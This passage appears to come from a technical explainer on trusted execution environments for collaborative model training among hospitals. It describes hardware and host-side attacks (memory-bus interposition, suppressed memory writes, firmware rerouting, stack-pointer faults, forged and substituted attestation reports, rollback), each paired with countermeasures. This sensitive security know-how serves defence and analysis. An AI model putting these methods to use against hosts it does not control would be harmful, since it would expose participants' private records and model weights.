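The hospitals first read the training program's source code and compute its hash, or digital fingerprint. The host, the party that runs the machine, then starts the program in a TEE. The processor hashes what it has loaded, puts the hash in a report, and signs the report with a key that the manufacturer has endorsed. Each hospital checks that the signature is genuine and that the hash matches the agreed one. It also sends a fresh random number, called a challenge, which the report must contain, so that the host can't reuse an old report.

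The hospital still needs an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE. Takagi and Hasegawa (2025), in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, describe the usual method, Diffie-Hellman key exchange. With very small numbers, the TEE might choose the secret 14, calculate $2^{14}$, divide by 101 and send the remainder, 22. The hospital chooses the secret 9 and sends 7, the remainder of $2^9$. Each side then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, and both get the same remainder:

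$$22^{9} \equiv 7^{14} \equiv 20 \pmod{101}$$

An eavesdropper sees 22 and 7 but neither secret, and couldn't work out the shared 20 if the numbers were realistically large. The TEE includes its 22 in the signed report, which shows the hospital that the number came from the approved program. The hospital then encrypts its records and uses the shared number to send the TEE the key that decrypts them.

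Each step depends on an assumption that a cheat can try to break.

| Step | What the hospitals assume |
|---|---|
| They agree on a program and its hash | The program has no flaw that leaks records or weights |
| The TEE signs a report | The processor has set up its protections correctly, and nobody else has its signing key |
| They check the report and send their keys | The report comes from the machine at the other end of the connection |
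| Training runs | Memory stays secret and up to date, and any graphics processors are protected too |
| The TEE releases the agreed output | The host lets the output through to everyone |

The last assumption is weak because the host can block messages, so a single TEE can't guarantee that either everyone receives the model or no one does. The attestation also doesn't show whether the hospitals' records are true.

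### At the coordinator or at each participant

The hospitals could also keep their records on their own servers and use a TEE only to combine updates. Each hospital trains as usual, checks the report from the coordinator's TEE and sends it an encrypted update. The program inside can read the ten updates, so it can take a median or run Krum at ordinary speed, while the coordinator sees only the result. Under other forms of secure aggregation, robust rules like these require much slower calculations on hidden numbers. Takagi and Hasegawa add that clients do less work than under secure multi-party computation (MPC).

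A TEE at the coordinator protects the hospitals from the coordinator but doesn't show that they trained honestly. The group can check this by putting a TEE at each hospital to report on the local training, but each hospital then owns the machine that the others rely on to catch it cheating.

### Reading memory traffic

A processor encrypts a TEE's data before sending them to the memory chips, so someone who taps the connection sees only encrypted values. On current servers, however, the same value at the same address is always encrypted the same way. Suppose a program repeatedly stores either 0 or 1 at one address, and an observer sees the encrypted values K7 and Q2. If the observer learns that K7 means 0, they can read everything the program later stores there.

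Researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik disclosed an attack based on this weakness in October 2025. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that hobbyists could assemble the equipment from second-hand parts for under \$1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about \$170,000. The attacker needs physical access to a machine and control of its software.

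This method is poorly suited to reading a model's weights directly. The encryption works on 128-bit blocks, each holding eight 16-bit weights, and $2^{128}$ possible blocks are far too many for anyone to compile a dictionary of their encrypted forms. Secret keys are easier to recover because the calculations that use them look up values in small tables that an observer can learn to recognise.

Chuang and colleagues used this to extract the key that signs attestation reports on a fully updated Intel processor, and they needed only a single signing operation. With the key, they could sign a report for any program on any machine, even one without a TEE. A dishonest hospital that hosted the joint run could do the same and send the other nine a valid report for the agreed program. It could then receive their records on an ordinary computer, copy the weights and train the model however it liked.

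The same weakness can undermine checks on graphics processors, which do most of the calculation when a group trains a large neural network. NVIDIA's processors produce their own attestation reports. Chuang and colleagues presented a report from another computer as their own and passed NVIDIA's checks while running work on a graphics processor without TEE protection.

AMD's newest server processors can hide encrypted memory from the host's software, but this doesn't stop someone from tapping the wires. The team recovered signing keys from a protected virtual machine on one of these processors. (A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares real hardware with others.)

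According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that updating a processor's microcode, its built-in control program, cannot change how existing chips encrypt memory. The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, reports that the researchers recommend software countermeasures but expect them to be expensive. It also found no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory. This is only mildly reassuring, because a forged report passes the usual checks and a victim might never notice the attack.

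### Suppressing memory writes

Encryption alone doesn't provide freshness, the assurance that data are current. Suppose a round of training raises one of the model's weights from 3.00 to 4.00. If a device on the memory connection blocks the write, the old value stays in place. The TEE later reads 3.00, which decrypts correctly, and continues as though the round had never happened.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed how much damage this gap can do. The researchers built a small circuit board from parts costing \$159, excluding development and assembly. An attacker who controls the server's software needs only one brief visit to install the board and can do the rest remotely. The board runs at full speed, whereas the TEE.fail equipment was easier to notice because it had to slow down the memory.

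The team attacked Intel's TDX, which protects whole virtual machines, rather than a model's weights. It suppressed writes to the tables that control which memory each machine can reach. The attacker's own virtual machine could then change data it should not have been able to access, including the hash recorded when that machine started. The processor signed a valid report containing the hash of a trusted program while a different program was running. A hospital that relied on this report would send its records to a program written by the attacker.

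The researchers also read the memory of other virtual machines. One method switched a victim machine into a debugging mode that lets the host copy its memory. Each attempt had a 50 per cent chance of working, so if attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five works is about 97 per cent. The attacker could then restore the original data, and the victim machine would keep running with no sign of tampering.

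The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) explains that the team demonstrated these attacks on other machines only in TDX's default mode. A stronger optional mode checks memory more thoroughly, but an attacker can still forge the report of its own virtual machine. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the effect on AMD's counterpart to TDX, SEV-SNP, as more limited, and adds that a simple software patch isn't feasible for any of the affected systems.

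### Faults that need no physical access

A host can sometimes break a TEE using software alone. AMD's design doesn't trust the motherboard's firmware, the software that prepares the machine when it starts, because the host can replace it. But this firmware also helps configure the connections inside the processor. XCA, a research site on attacks of this kind, explains that this is dangerous because AMD's security processor sets up the TEE by writing to memory, and relies on its messages reaching the right place.

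*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack in which malicious firmware diverts some of the messages that should fill in a table recording which parts of memory belong to which virtual machine. The table never gets its proper contents, but the security processor still reports that everything is ready. The host can then read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware (*Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*) reports a success rate of 100 per cent without running code inside the victim's virtual machine.

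Unlike the attacks on memory connections, this one has a fix. Schlüter and colleagues reported the flaw to AMD in August 2025, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists firmware updates. The researchers confirmed the attack on Zen 5 processors, and Tom's Hardware notes that AMD's list also covers Zen 3 and Zen 4. AMD's severity score counts a loss of integrity but not of confidentiality, although the published attack also exposes the contents of memory. Hospitals that want to keep their records secret should therefore treat the flaw as more serious than the score suggests.

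Fixing one attack route may leave others open. XCA's *Mior* (September 2026) describes another software-only attack on AMD's system. The attack redirects the security processor's memory reads and writes to a device that the attacker controls. The device passes the start-up checks while the real protections remain unset, so the host can again read memory, change it or forge reports.

*StackWarp* (2026) describes a different fault, which affects a running TEE. Many processors let two programs share one core, a feature called simultaneous multithreading. The host can use a hidden setting on its half of the core to shift the stack pointer of the protected machine on the other half. The stack pointer marks where a program keeps its temporary values and the address it should return to after a subtask, so changing it can make the program run the wrong instructions.

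The paper demonstrates four attacks. One recovers a private encryption key, another bypasses a password check, and the other two gain administrator rights inside the protected machine. With those rights, a dishonest host could copy the weights or change the training program after the hospitals had checked the report. The attack worked on a fully patched Zen 5 processor, and the paper calls for a change to the microcode or hardware. It warns that leaving simultaneous multithreading on undermines the integrity of the TEE, so switching it off is the obvious precaution, though this reduces speed somewhat.

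### A valid report from the wrong machine

A report can be entirely genuine and still come from a machine other than the one receiving the records. Suppose the ten hospitals forget to check that the TEE's 22 appears in the report. A dishonest host can start the approved program in a real TEE, pass its report on to a hospital, and replace the 22 with a number of its own. It chooses the secret 5 and sends $2^5 = 32$. The hospital, whose secret is still 9, now shares a key with the host:

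$$32^{9} \equiv 7^{5} \equiv 41 \pmod{101}$$

The hospital has checked a genuine report for the right program, but its records go straight to the host, which can copy them. The host can also train a model of its choice and return that model's answers.

This attack requires control of the host or network, but not physical access or a processor flaw. The remedy is to tie the report to one connection. In the many systems that send data over TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web connections, the report must cover the key of the connection in use, and each participant must check that it does.

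Even then, the report proves only that some genuine TEE holds the right key, and that TEE could be in a guarded data centre or in the cheat's own office. Chuang and colleagues exploited a similar gap when they borrowed the NVIDIA report from another computer, because the checks did not establish that the graphics processor was in the same computer as the rest of the system.

Takagi and Hasegawa describe the same difficulty when a TEE relies on a second security chip in its own machine. In a Cuckoo attack, the host connects the TEE to a distant chip that the attacker controls. The TEE can't tell whether the chip is local, and timing the chip's responses doesn't help much on a fast network.

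### When the owner of the machine is the cheat

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the attack doesn't change the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Both companies repeated this view after DDRop. They argue that server TEEs defend against malicious software, while the data centre operator handles physical security.

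This position leaves out the attacks in the table. Each can lead to both theft and altered training, although not every team demonstrated both.

| Attack | Access the cheat needs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Physical access to one machine and control of its software | No microcode fix for existing Intel processors, and none planned by AMD |
| DDRop | One brief visit and control of the host's software | No simple software patch |
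| Fabricked | Control of the firmware and host software | AMD's firmware updates |
| StackWarp | Control of the host software | Switching off simultaneous multithreading, or a change to the processor |
| Substituted connection | Control of the host or network | Tying the report to the connection's key |

The vendors' position is reasonable if ten hospitals rent a machine from a large cloud company that has guards, cameras, a reputation to lose and no interest in their model. It is much less reasonable if one of the hospitals keeps the machine in its basement, because that hospital can open the case at any time if it wants to cheat. In open training, every participant owns its hardware, so physical access is normal. Chuang and colleagues make the same point about blockchain services that let anyone join from anywhere with a valid report.

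In an article carried by Wombatech (2025), Moore, a security specialist with more than 30 years of experience, finds it surprising that Intel and AMD exclude physical access "when it's the entire point". The article's author considers the assurances that more than a dozen organisations give about TEEs confusing, misleading or false. Participants in a joint run should therefore check what the manufacturer promises as well as what the host tells them.

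A guarded data centre does not fully protect against TEE.fail, because the attack needs physical access to only one trusted processor, which the attacker may have bought for the purpose. The attacker can then use that processor's key to sign reports for an unprotected program running somewhere else. Unless participants check which processor signed a report, they may wrongly think they are dealing with a machine in a guarded building.

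AMD sometimes fixes faults that it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that required physical access and fell outside the company's threat model, but AMD still released firmware fixes in December 2025 as an extra layer of defence. Firmware could fix that fault, whereas stopping attacks on memory connections would take new hardware. Whether a company fixes a fault may therefore depend as much on how difficult the repair is as on whether the fault falls within its threat model.

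### Hosts and locations that participants can trust

The simplest defence is to put the machine with a host that gains nothing from cheating. The hospitals could rent it from a company that doesn't use medical models, under a contract that bars all the hospitals from entering the building. The host's employees remain a risk. De Meulemeester and colleagues list dishonest technicians, tampering during delivery and orders from law enforcement as ways to get physical access, and their device requires only brief access.

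A deposit from the host would add little protection unless someone had a fair chance of catching the host tampering. As shown earlier, the deposit needed to deter a thief is the value of the model divided by the probability of detection. If the model is worth \$5 million and an attack has a 1 per cent chance of being detected, the deposit must exceed \$500 million. If regular inspections raised that chance to 50 per cent, the deposit would only need to exceed \$10 million.

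Participants can also check where the processor is. Chuang and colleagues report that several services have begun to verify that a TEE runs in a secure cloud. A stricter method is to list the individual processors in safe places and refuse keys to all others. Someone who extracts a signing key from their own processor then can't use it to join, because that processor isn't on the list.

For ten hospitals, such a list might contain only a few machines, which an independent inspector could record at installation. The method works less well for open training, where the organisers want computing power from strangers. They could accept only processors in approved data centres, but that would exclude many of the participants they want. A list also fails if a participant tampers with a listed processor after the inspection.

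### Memory that detects old values

A better TEE would detect when memory returned an old value. It could attach a version number to every block of data and increase it with each write. If those numbers were stored in ordinary memory, an attacker could restore them along with the old data, so the processor would also need a way to check the numbers.

A tree of checks is one way to detect that an attacker has restored an old block of data. Each entry at the lowest level covers a few blocks, and each higher entry covers several entries in the level below. The processor keeps the single top entry on the chip, where the attacker can't change it, so restoring an old block causes a mismatch further up the tree.

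The tree gets taller as the memory grows. Suppose a block holds 64 bytes and each entry covers eight items below it. A memory of 512 megabytes contains about 8.4 million blocks and needs eight levels, because

$$8^7 < 2^{23} < 8^8$$

One terabyte contains about 17 billion ($2^{34}$) blocks and needs twelve levels. A processor can avoid checking every level on each access by keeping recently used entries on the chip. But training constantly moves weights and intermediate values in and out of memory, so the checks would still add a lot of traffic.

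The manufacturers gave up stronger protection to support more memory. Chuang and colleagues note that Intel's move from its older design to the server version raised the memory limit from 512 megabytes to one terabyte. At two bytes each, about 268 million weights fit in 512 megabytes, and training needs room for other values too. A 72-billion-weight model like Covenant-72B takes up 144 gigabytes, so the older design would be of little use for large models.

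Existing machines can't get this protection through an ordinary update. Researchers told manufacturers in 2025 that defending against Battering RAM, an attack on servers with an older type of memory, would require a fundamental redesign of memory encryption (The Hacker News, 2025).

### Audits by the clients

The host can also give a TEE old data without attacking its memory connection. A program in a TEE loses its working data when the machine crashes, so it may save encrypted copies to disk. The host can't read these copies, but it can keep several and give the TEE an old one after a restart.

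This matters for training methods that add random noise to hide individual updates. In the example round, the ten hospitals' updates add up to 10.00. Suppose the TEE adds secret noise of 0.37 and releases 10.37. The host restores the state from before the round and runs it again without the first hospital. In a simplified version of the attack, the TEE repeats the same noise and releases 9.08 + 0.37 = 9.45. The host subtracts this from 10.37 and gets 0.92, the first hospital's update.

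Takagi and Hasegawa studied this problem for large groups of phones. They use a method in which the noise in one round depends on the noise in earlier rounds. This lowers the total noise but requires the TEE to keep a record of earlier rounds. A malicious coordinator could repeat a round with different clients, some of them under its control, and use what it learned to recover updates.

One solution is to have randomly chosen clients audit each round. The trusted execution environment (TEE) produces a proof that it started from the latest valid state and chose clients according to the rules. It completes the aggregation only after the auditors have checked the proof. The host can still feed the TEE an old state, but honest auditors will reject the result.

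Random selection makes it hard for a dishonest coordinator to arrange for friendly auditors. If a tenth of a very large group is corrupt and all eight auditors in a round must approve, the chance that every one of them is corrupt is

$$0.1^8 = 10^{-8}$$

Takagi and Hasegawa give the same figure as an example of the failure rate their system can reach. In practice some phones drop out, so a system that doesn't wait for every auditor would need more auditors for the same protection. The extra work for each client is small and stays constant as the group grows. A malicious client can't stop the training by sending false audit results.

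The calculation is less favourable for hospitals. If three of ten hospitals collude and the TEE picks three auditors at random, the chance that all three are colluders is one in 120. This would happen about eight times in 1,000 rounds. With so few members, though, all ten can audit every round, and the coordinator would then have to fool every honest hospital.

Other ways to prevent a rollback have drawbacks. A TEE could run without saving its state, but then one crash would destroy all of it. Several TEEs could agree on the latest state, but this puts much more code inside the TEEs, and some of these systems stop permanently if most of the machines crash at once. Client audits avoid both problems and need only one server with a TEE. They still depend on genuine attestation, so a host that has stolen a signing key could also fake the proofs.

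### Attesting a participant's own training

*Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses TEEs to check the participants instead of the coordinator. Its system, Sentinel, is unrelated to the SENTINEL verifiers for open training. The training runs outside the TEE, which would be too small for it on many devices. A recorder inside the TEE tracks which steps the program carries out and how it uses important values such as the weights, gradients and error.

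At the end of a round, client $k$ sends its update $\Delta_k$ with the signature

$$\sigma_k = \text{Sign}\big(H(P_k, V_k, \Delta_k, c_k)\big)$$

Here $P_k$ is the record of the program's path, $V_k$ the record of the values it used, $c_k$ the coordinator's challenge for this round and $H$ a hash. The coordinator compares the path with the one the training program should take. It also checks, for example, that the weights changed only in the proper training steps. If any check fails, it leaves the update out of the average.

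A hospital that replaces its 1.00 with −9 after training would fail this check. A free rider that sends the difference between two old models would also fail, because it has no record of the training that should have produced that update. It can't reuse an earlier record, since every round has a new challenge. Unlike robust aggregation, the system accepts a children's hospital's unusual update as long as the training was correct.

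Zhang and colleagues built a prototype on Raspberry Pis, which are small, inexpensive computers, and report low overhead in time and memory. The approach adds far less overhead than a zero-knowledge proof, but the group has to trust the hardware and the privileged software that manages each device's memory. Zhang and colleagues consider attackers who break into other people's devices through software flaws. A dishonest hospital poses a harder problem because it administers its own computers and might be able to change the privileged software. The system doesn't directly defend against physical attacks.

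It also can't verify the records. The program marks its dataset as read-only after loading it, so nobody can alter the data unnoticed during training. But as with a zero-knowledge proof of training, a hospital can falsify its records beforehand and still pass every check. Zhang and colleagues describe their system as a defence against data poisoning, but it defends only against tampering after the data is loaded.

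A scanner could sign each image at capture, which would make invented scans easier to detect. The signature would not verify the diagnosis, which a doctor enters later, so the group would still need somebody to compare a sample of the labels with the patients' files.

### Several vendors and secret shares

A group can depend less on any one TEE by using hardware from several manufacturers. For example, it could run the same training on an Intel machine and an AMD machine, with different owners, and compare the results. If someone altered the training on only one machine, the results would not match. If each TEE independently has a 5 per cent chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 0.25 per cent. As in refereed delegation, the comparison works only if the machines round numbers in exactly the same way.

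Duplication makes theft easier, however, because both machines hold all the records and weights. The chance that at least one of them fails is

$$1 - 0.95^2 = 0.0975$$

or nearly 10 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single machine. The two failures may not be independent either. Fabricked affects only AMD, but TEE.fail and DDRop exploit weaknesses in the memory encryption of both companies.

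The group can protect secrets by dividing them into secret shares and sending each share to a TEE with a different owner. An owner that breaks into its own TEE then sees only one share, which reveals nothing. If each of three TEEs has a 5 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is about one in 8,000. The servers would train with MPC, and attestation would show that each was running the correct program.

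This makes stealing the model much harder than altering it. Under a passively secure protocol, a cheating participant can alter the training as soon as any one of the three TEEs fails, which has a probability of about 14 per cent. An actively secure protocol would prevent this. Its overhead might be acceptable for a small model and very sensitive records, but probably not for a large language model.

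### Changes to the hardware

Manufacturers are changing their TEEs, but the changes announced so far don't fix the weaknesses in server memory. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will stop adding SGX, its older type of TEE, to server processors after the next generation and will concentrate on TDX. Intel will support existing SGX systems into the early 2030s. It doesn't give security as the reason for the change.

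SGX protects a selected part of a program, while TDX protects an entire virtual machine. TDX is easier to use because developers hardly have to change their programs, but participants have to trust everything in the virtual machine, including its operating system. Takagi and Hasegawa used SGX as their main example and tried to keep the trusted code small enough to verify. Keeping it that small will be harder with TDX.

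Intel also plans better attestation and protected connections between a virtual machine and devices such as graphics processors. These connections could make it harder to pass off unprotected hardware as part of a TEE. Intel has not announced when the features will be available, and Tom's Hardware doesn't mention a memory freshness check among them.

AMD has announced chips with a layer of sensors that detects physical tampering and can stop the chip from starting. According to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, samples are due in the second half of 2027, and AMD warns that the chips are not tamper-proof. These are specialised chips for uses such as defence systems and industrial equipment, not the server processors on which groups would train a model together. The sensors also guard the back of the chip, while TEE.fail and DDRop attack the connection between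 a processor and its memory.
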